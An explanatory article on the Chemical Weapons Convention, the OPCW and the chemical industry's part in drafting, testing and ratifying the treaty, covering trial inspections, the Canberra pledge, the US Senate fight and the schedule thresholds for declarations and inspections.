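# The chemical industry's cooperation with the OPCW, Responsible Care, and what it implies for AI companies

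## What are the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW and Responsible Care?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is an international treaty that bans chemical weapons and provides for checks that states are complying. It opened for signature in 1993, came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements it. The CWC also applies to ordinary chemical companies, whereas most disarmament treaties concern governments and their armed forces. Many of these companies must report on what they make and let international inspectors into their plants. Responsible Care is the chemical industry's own programme of commitments on health, safety, the environment and security. It began in Canada in 1985.

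### Why a weapons ban reaches civilian plants

A state can destroy its whole stock of mustard agent, which severely damages the skin, eyes and lungs, and still have everything it needs to make more. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment explained that nuclear weapons require a large, specialised and costly industrial base, while chemical agents require only commercial equipment that almost any country can buy. Nearly all the chemicals that go into these agents also go into pesticides, medicines, plastics or paints. The study gives the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint-pen ink that can be turned into mustard agent in a single chemical step.

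Thiodiglycol is a dual-use chemical, meaning that it has lawful civilian uses but can also serve as a weapon or an ingredient of one. It is also a precursor, which the treaty defines broadly as any reactant that takes part at any stage in making a toxic chemical. Some dual-use chemicals can be used as weapons without conversion. One is chlorine, which the industry made in bulk in 1915 and still does. It was the first gas that Germany released on the battlefield that year.

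Satellites, a mainstay of earlier arms control, are a poor way to tell lawful chemical production from unlawful, so inspectors have to visit the sites. Inspecting only government sites would not be enough. The Office of Technology Assessment took seriously the possibility that a company might make warfare agents under contract to a foreign power without its own government knowing.

Earlier arms-control treaties had subjected few private businesses to inspection. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let Soviet inspectors into two American aerospace plants. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty involved inspections at a fairly small number of civilian nuclear facilities, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no effective verification. By contrast, the United States alone had roughly 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants in 1993, with about a third of the world's capacity.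 Thakur and Haru (2006), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a United Nations University book, judged that no other treaty had monitored the private sector as widely or as deeply.

### What the treaty prohibits

The 1925 Geneva Protocol, the CWC's main forerunner, banned the use of chemical weapons in war but left states free to make and keep them, as the major powers did. The CWC also bans making and keeping them. In its first article (*Article I*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, to make military preparations for using them, or to help or encourage anyone else to do what the treaty forbids. Members must also destroy the weapons they have, the plants that made them, and any weapons they abandoned on another member's territory. They may use tear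 gas and similar riot control agents for policing, but not as a method of warfare.

All this depends on what a chemical weapon is, and a ban on every poisonous substance would shut down much of modern industry. The treaty's drafters solved the problem by defining the weapon through its purpose. In the text of Article II that the OPCW publishes, toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and only so long as their types and quantities fit those purposes. Munitions and equipment built to release toxic chemicals as weapons fall under the definition too. The permitted purposes are:

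- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful uses
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a way of fighting
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

A drum of thiodiglycol is therefore a lawful raw material in an ink factory, but a chemical weapon if whoever holds it intends to make mustard agent, even before any reaction takes place. Inspectors cannot observe intent, but they can check whether the quantities at a plant fit its stated business, so the second half of the test matters a great deal in practice.

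Specialists call this definition the general-purpose criterion. Its advantage is that it covers even substances nobody has yet thought of using. In February 2026, for example, five European governments announced that they had concluded that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny died of poisoning with epibatidine, a toxin that comes from a South and Central American frog and can also be synthesised in laboratories. The head of the OPCW replied that the toxin's origin made no difference, because any toxic chemical that someone uses to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). The treaty's three lists of chemicals, called Schedules, determine what states must report and what inspectors may check, but the ban also covers chemicals that are not on them.

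### Who belongs to it, and what the OPCW is

Four countries are not parties to the convention. According to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. Membership has not changed since at least June 2018, when the OPCW's *Status of Participation in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018) listed 193 members. All members have the same obligations, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep the weapons that it denies to the rest. Equal treatment also mattered to industry, because a company would have had good reason to object to inspections that its foreign competitors escaped.

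All of these states sit in the OPCW's principal organ, the Conference of the States Parties, which elects a smaller Executive Council. The Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, employs the inspectors and collects the members' reports. Its powers to investigate are limited. When allegations of chemical weapons use came out of the civil war in Sudan, the Director-General told members that his staff had no authority to take up the matter unless a state asked them to and provided sufficient evidence.

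In July 2023 the OPCW finished verifying the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared. This excludes anything members hid, and Syria, for one, had hidden part of its programme. Even if members had declared and destroyed every old weapon, civilian industry would still have its chemicals, equipment and skills, and the treaty's work in that industry has no end date.

### From the treaty to the company

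Only states can join the CWC or have duties under it. A chemical manufacturer has to follow the treaty's rules because its government has turned them into national law.

The convention applies to companies through national law. The OPCW's *Article VII* requires each state to prohibit "natural and legal persons" on its territory, meaning individuals and organisations such as companies, from doing anything the treaty forbids the state itself to do, and to back the prohibition with criminal penalties. Those penalties must also apply to the state's citizens abroad. A separate article requires each state to ensure that toxic chemicals within its jurisdiction serve only permitted purposes, which is why industry has reporting and inspection duties. A foreign-owned plant is subject to the law of the country where it is located.

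Each state must also set up or designate a national authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW on its behalf. In most countries with a chemical industry, this office gathers companies' figures, passes the state's declaration to The Hague and accompanies the inspectors. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) describes the national authority as the only official institution entitled to share information with the Secretariat. So a plant manager does not report to the OPCW, and the OPCW does not fine or prosecute the plant. If a company conceals production, its own state has to deal with it, and that state may have to answer to the other members.

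In Britain, for example, Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, before the treaty came into force. The UK National Authority now sits in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, and the government must report to Parliament every year on declarations, inspections and licences, as in the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. India's act of 2000 has a schedule that reprints articles of the treaty word for word under the heading *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*, a title also used by the NACWC, India's national authority. According to the act's explanatory text, published by the legal database Indian Kanoon, officials would have to collect data continuously, and to deadlines, from industrial units all over the country.

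The OPCW says a country with little or no chemical industry to declare can staff its national authority with one or two people in an existing ministry, while a country with a large industry may need a separate agency.

This arrangement works only where the national law exists. In November 2025, twenty-eight years after the treaty came into force, the OPCW counted 131 members with comprehensive legislation and 62, nearly a third, with partial measures or none. Many of those 62 presumably have few plants worth inspecting. Still, a government without a full law may have no way to compel or punish the companies whose compliance it has promised.

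### The trade associations

Companies took part in making the treaty mostly through their trade associations. The most prominent was the US Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), renamed the American Chemistry Council (ACC) in 2000. Europe's national associations act together through Cefic, now the European Chemical Industry Council, which the Office of Technology Assessment listed in 1993 as the Council of European Chemical Industry Federations. The Japan Chemical Industry Association and the Canadian, Australian and British associations also took part in the talks. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association separately represented smaller American manufacturers.

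The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) represents the industry globally. Its members are associations rather than individual manufacturers. The ICCA has a joint steering committee with the OPCW and, under it, a Chemical Industry Coordination Group dating from 2015. The ICCA describes the industry as a "partner and resource" to governments and the OPCW, as well as an object of inspection. That is a fair description of the working relationship, but the relationship gives the ICCA no legal standing. It has no vote in the Conference and cannot accept a treaty duty for any company.

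A trade association is a private body that firms join by choice. It can make a code of conduct a condition of membership, ask members for data, require them to pay for an audit and, as a last resort, expel them. It cannot search a plant against the owner's will or send anyone to prison, and competition law restricts what rival firms may agree among themselves. Above all, it has no power over companies that never joined. In 1993 the CMA had 180 member companies, which together owned more than 90 per cent of American chemical production capacity. That share put the CMA in an excellent position to speak for the industry, but it gave less assurance against weapons-making, because the remaining firms included many small ones and a dangerous quantity of a warfare agent can be made with very little capacity. The Office of Technology Assessment expected even the US government to have trouble finding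 all the smaller firms the treaty would cover.

### Responsible Care

Responsible Care is the best-known code of this sort. The Canadian chemical producers' association started it in 1985, shortly after the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, and associations in other countries adopted it. Participating companies commit to managing the risks of their plants and products, including accidents, pollution, harm to workers' health and, more recently, theft and attack. ICCA oversees the programme worldwide, while the national associations run it and set the detailed requirements for their members.

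The CMA began to support a negotiated ban on chemical weapons in 1978, seven years before Responsible Care existed. At least in the United States, then, the industry's support for the CWC did not grow out of the programme, although ICCA calls it "a natural extension" of Responsible Care. The CWC is binding law between states, and a company that breaks the national law implementing it can be prosecuted. The inspectors work for an international organisation that the industry does not control. Responsible Care is a condition of membership in an industry association, which writes the rules and decides how to check them, and whose heaviest penalty is expulsion. The two cover only partly the same subjects. OPCW inspections do not check whether a plant pollutes a nearby river, and a good record under Responsible Care does not exempt a plant from making declarations to its government.

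### Timeline

- **1925:** States agree the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Part of the US chemical industry lobbies against ratification, and the United States does not ratify until 1975.
- **Early 1970s:** Negotiators in Geneva begin work on a treaty that would also ban production and stockpiling.
- **1978:** The CMA begins to support a global ban.
- **1985:** Responsible Care begins in Canada.
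- **1989:** Governments and industry meet in Canberra, where the main trade associations pledge to work for the treaty.
- **3 September 1992:** The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva adopts the text.
- **13 January 1993:** The CWC opens for signature in Paris.
- **29 April 1997:** The CWC comes into force with 87 members, and the OPCW starts work.
- **2000:** The CMA becomes the American Chemistry Council.
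- **2013:** Syria joins the treaty. The OPCW later finds its declaration of weapons inaccurate and incomplete.
- **July 2023:** The OPCW completes its verification that members have destroyed all declared stockpiles.
- **July 2026:** Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, takes over as Director-General, as TASS reports in *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.
- **November 2026:** The members hold their 31st annual conference. Britain, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, warns that the norm against chemical weapons is under greater pressure than at any time since 1993, and calls Russia the gravest threat to the treaty.

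## How did chemical companies help write the treaty and get it ratified?

Governments negotiated the CWC in Geneva, in the Conference on Disarmament and its predecessors, where chemical companies had no seat. The companies helped by opening their plants to visiting experts, advising delegations on the draft, letting officials rehearse inspections at their sites and, in the United States, lobbying a reluctant Senate to approve the treaty. They had the most influence on the procedures for inspecting their own sites and on the protection of their trade secrets. Governments settled the larger political questions, such as whether a state could refuse an inspection, largely without them.

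### Plant visits and the Geneva consultations

*The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a United Nations guide to the talks, reports that some governments, particularly the American and British, would not accept a chemical weapons ban as simple and unverified as the Biological Weapons Convention. Armies had used chemical weapons repeatedly and thought them more useful than biological ones. The negotiators therefore had to find out whether an inspector inside a working plant could tell that it was not making warfare agents.

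Scientists outside government were already studying how to check that countries were not making chemical weapons. Between 1970 and 1972 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) hosted specialists from East and West who examined whether accounting for phosphorus, an element in nerve agents, could show that a country was not producing them. The Pugwash movement, an international network of scientists concerned with disarmament, began holding workshops on chemical weapons in 1974. In the late 1970s its participants visited chemical plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden. More visits to plants in the Netherlands, East Germany and elsewhere followed in the 1980s, during the negotiations.

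Trapp (2012), a former OPCW official, describes Pugwash in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* as an informal platform where negotiators could discuss matters not yet ready for formal talks, with help from people in industry and universities. Trapp does not tie the visits to any particular clause. Their main effect was probably to teach diplomats how a plant works and what records it keeps. The Pugwash study group was also the first to discuss a zone free of chemical weapons in Central Europe, an idea most Western governments later rejected.

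The industry began dealing directly and regularly with the negotiators in the 1980s, when there was a draft to discuss. The delegations had agreed on its structure in 1984 and called it the rolling text because they kept revising it. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco 1991) attributes the revival of the talks to the use of gas in the Iran–Iraq war and to better relations between Washington and Moscow. The main Western trade associations then took a cooperative line and declared their support in principle for a treaty, as the CMA had done in 1978. They met negotiators in Geneva and also consulted their own governments at home.

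The CMA and its counterparts wanted the draft to include adequate protection for confidential business information. For a chemical company, this is mainly the names of its customers and its process know-how, such as the temperatures, pressures and additives that determine how much product it gets from its raw materials. A competitor who learned these could copy the process or take the customers. The CMA did not ask for its members to be exempted. It later said that most of the new duties would fall on chemical manufacturers and that it accepted those duties.

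The CMA's influence on the treaty's wording is harder to establish. During the ratification debate, it said that "we helped write the provisions". The White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention repeated the remark in *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. It credited industry with helping to draft the reporting and inspection procedures and the safeguards for confidential information, but named no clauses. Both the CMA and the White House had reason to overstate industry's role, because they were trying to persuade senators that the treaty was safe for business. Still, the claim fits what the associations had been asking for, and by 1991 the draft treaty included an annex on protecting confidential information.

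Greco supported such protection but saw a danger in taking it too far. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, had kept companies' secrets well, but by 1991 critics complained that it told the public too little. An inspectorate that discloses almost nothing may satisfy companies but fail to convince other states that anyone is complying.

### Rehearsing an inspection

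In the summer of 1988 the Conference's committee on chemical weapons proposed that interested governments try out the draft rules at plants in their own countries. These national trial inspections depended on companies willing to admit inspectors, and they were the industry's most concrete contribution to the negotiations. Lewis (1989) reported in the New York Times article *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* that the United States, the Soviet Union, Sweden, Hungary, Italy and Brazil had all held one by early March 1989. Up to fifteen more countries planned to do so within weeks. The trials were also meant to accustom private companies to official inspectors.

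The American trial took three days in February 1989, at a plant in Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia. The Akzo Chemical Corporation, a subsidiary of a Dutch company, owned the plant and had volunteered for the trial. Officials from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency acted as inspectors under an agreement with the CMA. The plant was a realistic choice because it made chemicals that could go into weapons, and it would have faced regular inspection under the draft treaty.

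The Conference on Disarmament (1989) published detailed reports by West Germany and France on their trials. The West German government picked a difficult site, a multi-purpose unit inside a large chemical complex. The unit made about 100 tonnes a year of a chemical used in medicines, resins and corrosion inhibitors. The chemical was on Schedule 2, the middle one of the treaty's three lists. Making it took only a few weeks a year. The rest of the time, the unit made some thirty other products, and the operators could switch it from one product to another within a week.

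A group of government experts acted as the future international inspectorate. They first sent the company a questionnaire based on the draft treaty. On 24 January 1989 they made a preliminary visit, toured the unit, and agreed with the managers where to take samples and how to handle confidential information. Inspectors could read the figures on quantities, but the papers had to stay locked up at the plant and the figures could not appear in the inspectors' report. Inspectors could not see the details of the chemical reaction, which were considered unnecessary for checking compliance.

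The inspection itself took place on 9 February and lasted one day. The five inspectors had several tasks:

- They took samples in the production and storage areas and watched technicians analyse them in three laboratories, to confirm that each substance was what the managers said it was.
- They mixed the samples and had the mixture tested for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and aromatic compounds. None of these belonged in the process, and their presence could have pointed to a warfare agent or another chemical on Schedule 1, the most restricted list.
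- They measured the contents of a storage tank and checked the stock of finished product.
- They compared the company's declaration with its purchase receipts, sales lists, storage papers, weighing records and plant diary. The managers had covered the names of suppliers and customers and the process settings, but left the countries of destination visible.

The last task used a calculation called a mass balance. The inspectors used a conversion factor from the scientific literature to work out how much product the plant should have made from the raw material it had used. They then compared this amount with recorded production, sales and stocks. A gap would have meant that some of the material had gone somewhere the company had not declared. The figures agreed within the technical margin of error. The samples contained no trace of Schedule 1 chemicals, and the inspectors saw none of the safety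 equipment needed for making highly toxic chemicals.

The West German officials found the paperwork more informative than the tour. In a large company, so many documents depend on one another that a manager could hardly falsify one set without contradicting the rest, though the officials warned that this would not hold for small firms or isolated production units. Even at a large site, an inspector had trouble following a product through a unit with so many possible connections, and another unit in the same complex could make the same chemical unobserved, so records covering more than the inspected unit were better evidence than a technical inspection alone. The officials also doubted that a real inspection team could work as fast as they had. They had finished in one day because there were five of them and they had seen the plant two weeks earlier. Foreign inspectors arriving at short notice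 would need longer, and the new organisation would need more staff.

The French trial of March 1989 gave a better idea of the burden on a company. The plant did not make a scheduled chemical, so the participants treated one of its products as if it were on Schedule 2. Three inspectors spent two days on the inspection, but the whole exercise took seven days, including preparatory visits, negotiations and evaluation. Production never stopped, but supervisory staff spent as much time on the trial as a plant manager works in three months. To protect confidential information, the inspectors could write only in notebooks with numbered pages, which the plant supplied and collected at the end of each day, and a plant representative had to check any communication they had with the outside world.

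Sampling went badly in France. The plant's laboratory could not fit the analyses into its schedule, so the inspectors settled for air samples, and the results arrived after they had left. The records were again more useful, though the inspectors needed monthly returns over several years to judge whether output was normal. The inspectors also found a small diversion of an intermediate chemical that the company had planted for them.

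The trials took place under favourable conditions. The companies knew the dates, the inspectors had visited beforehand, and the inspectors and managers were compatriots. The planted diversion in France did test detection, but only once, and at a plant that was otherwise cooperating. The trials gave good evidence that inspectors could check a plant's declaration without halting production or learning its most valuable secrets, but much less evidence about what would happen at a plant whose owner or government was determined to deceive them.

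The trials mostly confirmed rules that negotiators had already put in the draft treaty. The September 1988 draft limited inspectors to what they needed to know, provided for a separate agreement with each inspected facility, and allowed sensitive papers to stay on site. The finished treaty kept these principles, and its confidentiality annex requires facility agreements to cover the storage of confidential information on site. French officials had recommended giving the plant 48 hours' notice. The final rules set the same minimum for Schedule 2 plants, but the French trial may not have been the reason.

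### Rabta and Imhausen

A scandal just before the trials made the industry's position more awkward. In the days before an international conference on chemical weapons opened in Paris on 7 January 1989, the US government publicly accused West German companies of helping Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. *Chemical Weapons Proliferation Mechanisms Behind the Imhausen/Rabta Affair* (Zanders, 1990) explains that the US had pursued the matter privately and had lost patience with West German inaction. Imhausen-Chemie was the company at the centre of the affair, which also involved Belgium. West Germany and Belgium both held inquiries and started work on tighter export laws.

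Governments could seldom be sure what a foreign chemical plant was for. For more than five years, West German intelligence believed that a Libyan site near Abu Kammash was a weapons plant equipped by German firms. It withdrew that assessment in October 1988, weeks before the affair over another Libyan plant, at Rabta, became public. Zanders suggests that this reversal may have made Bonn slower to act on the Rabta allegations, but admits that this is speculation.

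A company could also supply a weapons programme without breaking any rule. In 1983 the Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum delivered 500 tons of thiodiglycol, an ink solvent also used to make mustard gas, to Iraq. Iraq said it wanted the chemical for agricultural products. Belgium had no export controls on chemicals at the time, and nobody had yet reported Iraqi gas attacks. A Belgian parliamentary inquiry did not dispute the company's claim that the order had looked legitimate. Phillips stopped deliveries in 1984 after learning that Iraq was using mustard gas, before any Belgian controls were in force.

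Governments responded first with export controls. Twenty Western and neutral countries had been coordinating theirs since 1985 through an informal body called the Australia Group. Bernauer reports that at the end of the decade its members formally controlled nine chemicals and circulated a warning list of more than forty to companies. He thought such controls could raise the cost of a weapons programme but not reliably prevent one. Developing countries resented the controls as discriminatory, and some feared they would replace a treaty. Most governments agreed that only a global ban with verification could offer a lasting solution.

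### The Canberra conference

In September 1989 the Australian government brought chemical manufacturers and about 70 governments together in Canberra for the first joint conference of its kind. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* that 95 per cent of the world's chemical producers were represented. The American, European, Japanese and Australian industries had spent months negotiating a common statement. Iran and Iraq, both accused of using gas in their recent war, attended the conference, while Libya and Syria stayed away.

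In the seven-point statement, the manufacturers expressed their "unequivocal abhorrence of chemical warfare" and promised to help achieve a global ban. They called for all stockpiles and weapons plants to be destroyed and for governments to resolve their remaining differences over the treaty. According to Greco, many associations also said they were willing to monitor and regulate themselves while they waited for the treaty. An Australian industry delegate told reporters that the world's chemical industry had never before issued a joint statement on anything.

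The pledge mattered because the large producers had until then disagreed about inspections of their plants. Several plans were under discussion in Geneva in 1989, and they would have affected companies quite differently. Under the American plan, plants making chemicals that could go into weapons would be inspected regularly, and any state could demand unlimited challenge inspections of another state's chemical plants. Countries including China, India and Brazil found this too intrusive.

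West Germany proposed a register of all chemical works, with spot checks at those not regularly inspected. Diplomats told Lewis that this could mean several thousand inspections a year, and West Germany then offered to remove irrelevant plants from the list. Britain preferred to give each country a limited number of challenge inspections. The state that requested an inspection would have no representative on the team, which would also reduce the risk of industrial espionage.

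The Canberra statement promised political support without choosing between these plans or binding any company. Its last obstacle had been developing countries' worry that a ban would hold back their economies, rather than the choice of plan. After the statement, a government could no longer easily object to a treaty on the ground that its chemical industry would never accept inspections. Trapp considers the industry's backing critical to ratification in many countries.

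At a meeting with the Geneva delegations from 24 to 27 June 1991, the associations submitted a joint document with proposals for verifying that civilian plants were not making chemical weapons. In the same year SIPRI and Pugwash published a study of how inspectors could keep track of thiodiglycol, and it clarified many of the technical issues. The final treaty has something in common with West Germany's register. States must declare even plants that make only unscheduled organic chemicals, if the plants make enough of them, and inspectors may visit some of these plants, known as other chemical production facilities (OCPFs).

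### What governments decided without industry

Disagreement over whether the Soviet Union would admit foreign inspectors had held up the treaty longest. Until the end of the 1970s, Moscow maintained that states could rely mainly on national means of verification. In 1979 it accepted the possibility of inspections on request, but insisted that the state concerned could refuse. In 1982 it agreed to regular international checks on the destruction of weapons. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections without a right of refusal. The Soviet government rejected them as too intrusive, and accepted the American plan in principle only in 1987.

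Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, a doctoral thesis written with help from former negotiators, concludes that political change inside the Soviet Union critically influenced the outcome, and gives it more weight than the delegations' own wish for a compromise. No trade association brought about that change, but the better relations that followed made the industry's technical work useful, because rehearsing inspections had little point while one superpower would not allow them.

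Military interests explain several other decisions. France proposed letting states keep a "security stock" of chemical weapons during the ten years needed to destroy the large arsenals. Most other delegations objected that this would encourage the spread of the weapons, and President Mitterrand withdrew the idea in September 1988. In 1991, officials in Washington increasingly favoured a limited right to refuse inspections on request, mainly to protect military sites and secondarily to protect companies. The final treaty includes no such right, although managed access allows an inspected state to shield secrets unrelated to compliance.

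Governments also barred states from attaching reservations to the treaty's articles. A reservation lets a state join a treaty while exempting itself from a provision. Many countries had joined the Geneva Protocol while reserving the right to retaliate with gas, which reduced it to a ban on using gas first. The CWC's negotiators wanted to prevent states from joining and then opting out of challenge inspections. Some US senators objected that the rule infringed on their constitutional role.

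### The treaty reaches the US Senate

The United States signed the CWC in January 1993, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. Approval needed a two-thirds majority, which most observers expected. Republican presidents had negotiated the treaty, the armed forces supported it, and Congress had ordered the destruction of the American stockpile in 1985. But the administration was busy with domestic policy and did little to speed up ratification. In November 1994 the Republicans won control of the Senate, and Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who opposed the treaty outright, became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee.

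*The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) describes what followed in detail. Smithson and Parachini had spent months working for ratification, so they were not neutral observers. A bipartisan group got the treaty out of Helms's committee in 1996, and the Senate agreed to vote by mid-September, in the middle of a presidential election campaign. Opposition grew over the summer. In July, aides to Helms and to Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, invited industry representatives to a meeting and lectured them for an hour on the damage the treaty would do to their businesses. By late August, some Republican aides were refusing to see the industry's lobbyists at all. Then Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, came out against the treaty, and the White House withdrew it to avoid defeat.

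On 31 October 1996 Hungary became the 65th country to ratify, which meant that the treaty would come into force on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. That deadline revived the push for US ratification. If the United States stayed out, the treaty's trade restrictions would apply to American companies. Members may not trade in Schedule 1 chemicals with non-members, and three years after entry into force the same ban would cover Schedule 2 chemicals. Exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member would require a certificate from its government about their use.

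Negotiators had designed these restrictions to pressure hostile states that refused to join. The CMA calculated that the restrictions could put up to $600 million a year of American chemical sales at risk, and the White House working group used the figure in its campaign. The CMA had an interest in the outcome, and its figure counted sales exposed to the restrictions. Actual losses could have been smaller, especially before the Schedule 2 ban took effect in 2000. Even so, the estimate gave senators a commercial reason to vote for the treaty, and the CMA could make that argument to them whatever they thought of arms control.

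### Cost, secrets and searches

Opponents argued that the treaty would burden American business. In July 1996 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, published a paper titled *American Business Will Pay the Price*. Helms used a one-page Heritage brief in a press campaign aimed at twenty states, telling Texans, for example, that their state would be hit hardest. He later sent his Republican colleagues piles of paper that he said companies would have to fill in. Industry representatives responded by showing senators the actual forms, which were short. The industry had helped the government design and test them.

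The two sides also disagreed about how many companies the treaty would affect. Critics said 8,000. The White House working group said about 2,000, of which some 1,800 would only have to tick a box for the range of organic chemicals they produced, without naming them. Merely using these chemicals would create no duties. About 140 companies, many of them CMA members, were likely to face routine inspections and more detailed reporting.

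The critics' strongest argument concerned small firms, because the CMA mainly represented large ones. In September 1996 the National Federation of Independent Business, which had more than 600,000 small-business members, wrote of its "serious concern" about possible regulation, and opponents then cited it as opposing the treaty. The federation corrected them in early 1997, saying that it had never opposed ratification and now believed its members would not be affected. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association supported ratification. Its support is better evidence that small producers could tolerate the rules, because its 260 or so members were typically small and did make chemicals.

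Helms also listed the protection of confidential business data among his five main concerns, and other opponents warned that foreign inspectors might steal it. The companies could speak with some authority on this, since the secrets were theirs. They had pressed for the safeguards and taken part in trials of the procedures, and they judged the remaining risk acceptable. But that was a judgement about their own commercial interests, so it could not settle whether the treaty would catch cheats, or whether it was worth having while Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea remained outside.

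The constitutional objection was harder for the industry to answer. Critics said that inspections would violate the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches and the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. A trade association could support inspections, but it could not waive the rights of a company that objected. The administration eventually agreed to a condition requiring a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for challenge inspections in the United States.

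Critics also feared that the treaty's promise of freer trade in chemicals would force American companies to sell dangerous materials to hostile states. The CMA replied that the treaty did not override American export controls and would bring other countries closer to American standards. At a Senate hearing on 15 April 1997, Steve Forbes, the publisher and former presidential candidate, suggested that the industry's export earnings were a kind of blood money. The CMA's president, Fred Webber, testified in favour of the treaty at the same session. He was the only witness on that panel who represented companies that would routinely have to submit data and receive inspectors.

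### The bargain and the vote

Parachini (1997), in *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC*, writes that few senators could turn away the CMA's lobbyists without considering the political consequences. The association had campaigned hard, and its support carried extra weight because the industry had opposed the Geneva Protocol seventy years earlier. Yet the industry had also backed the treaty in 1996, when the Senate did not ratify it. The industry campaigned harder the second time, but by then the election was also over, a deadline was approaching, and a new Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, had made ratification a priority.

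The White House also made concessions unrelated to chemicals to get the vote. It agreed to merge three independent foreign-policy agencies into the State Department, which Helms had long wanted, and to submit changes to two other arms-control treaties for the Senate's approval. On 17 April 1997 the Senate finally set a date for the vote. In the last days, treaty supporters still counted 15 to 20 Republicans as undecided. Dole then reversed his position and endorsed the treaty, and Lott announced his support on the day of the vote.

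The Senate approved the CWC on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed and five days before the treaty came into force. Every Democrat voted for it, while Republicans split 29 to 26 in favour. Senators could not attach reservations, so they had attached 28 conditions on how the United States would interpret and apply the treaty. Dole cited these safeguards when he changed his mind and backed the treaty, and they helped other Republicans justify voting for it.

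Some conditions merely clarified the treaty's obligations, but Krepon and colleagues considered one condition damaging. It required the president to certify that no sample collected during an inspection would leave the United States, and they expected China, Russia and Iran to claim the same privilege. The condition may have been meant to protect business and military secrets, although the treaty already included ways to protect them. Krepon and colleagues trace it to National Security Council staff, who had offered the concession before Republican aides insisted on it. Congress added more exemptions in the law implementing the treaty.

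## How do declarations and inspections of chemical plants work?

Companies report their chemicals through their national authority, and OPCW inspectors visit some of the declared plants to check the figures and look for signs of weapons production. Much of the procedure is based on trial inspections that governments and companies carried out in the late 1980s. The burden on a company depends on the chemical and the quantity.

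### The Schedules and their thresholds

The treaty's three Schedules rank chemicals by the risk they pose and the extent of their civilian use. Other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) form a fourth category. The US government explained in the Federal Register (1999) that they are declared to identify plants that could produce warfare agents or their precursors.

The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the thresholds for Schedule 2 in Part VII, for Schedule 3 in Part VIII and for OCPFs in Part IX. The notice periods for Schedule 1 also appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification, Duration and Frequency of Inspections*, which applies the treaty in the United States.

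| Category | What it covers | Declaration required above (per year) | Open to routine inspection above (per year) | Minimum notice | Longest visit | Limit on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents and related chemicals with little or no civilian use | 100 g for research, medical or pharmaceutical work; any amount for work on protection | Every declared production facility | 24 hours before arrival in the country (72 for the first visit) | No fixed limit | No fixed number |
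| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors with limited civilian use | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 96 hours | Two per site; no national limit |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals with a history as weapons or precursors that industry also makes in large quantities | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | Two per site; national limit shared with OCPFs |
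| OCPF | Plants making unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes in total, or 200 tonnes of one such chemical | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | Two per site; national limit shared with Schedule 3 |

Schedule 2 has three declaration thresholds because its chemicals differ in danger. Part A lists toxic chemicals, including one marked with an asterisk that has the 1 kg threshold. Part B lists precursors, which have a threshold of 1 tonne. India's national authority, the NACWC, tells companies that inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. That is true throughout Schedule 2, but the ratio is less than seven for Schedule 3, and both thresholds are 200 tonnes for plants making ordinary organic chemicals.

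Schedule 2 duties apply to plants that produce, process or consume a listed chemical. Processing means a physical operation such as blending or purifying, and consuming means turning the chemical into another one. A factory that buys a Schedule 2 chemical may therefore have the same duties as the one that made it. For Schedule 3, only producers declare their plants. The Schedule 2 rules also cover more past years than the Schedule 3 rules. A Schedule 2 site remains open to inspection if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to pass it in the next one.

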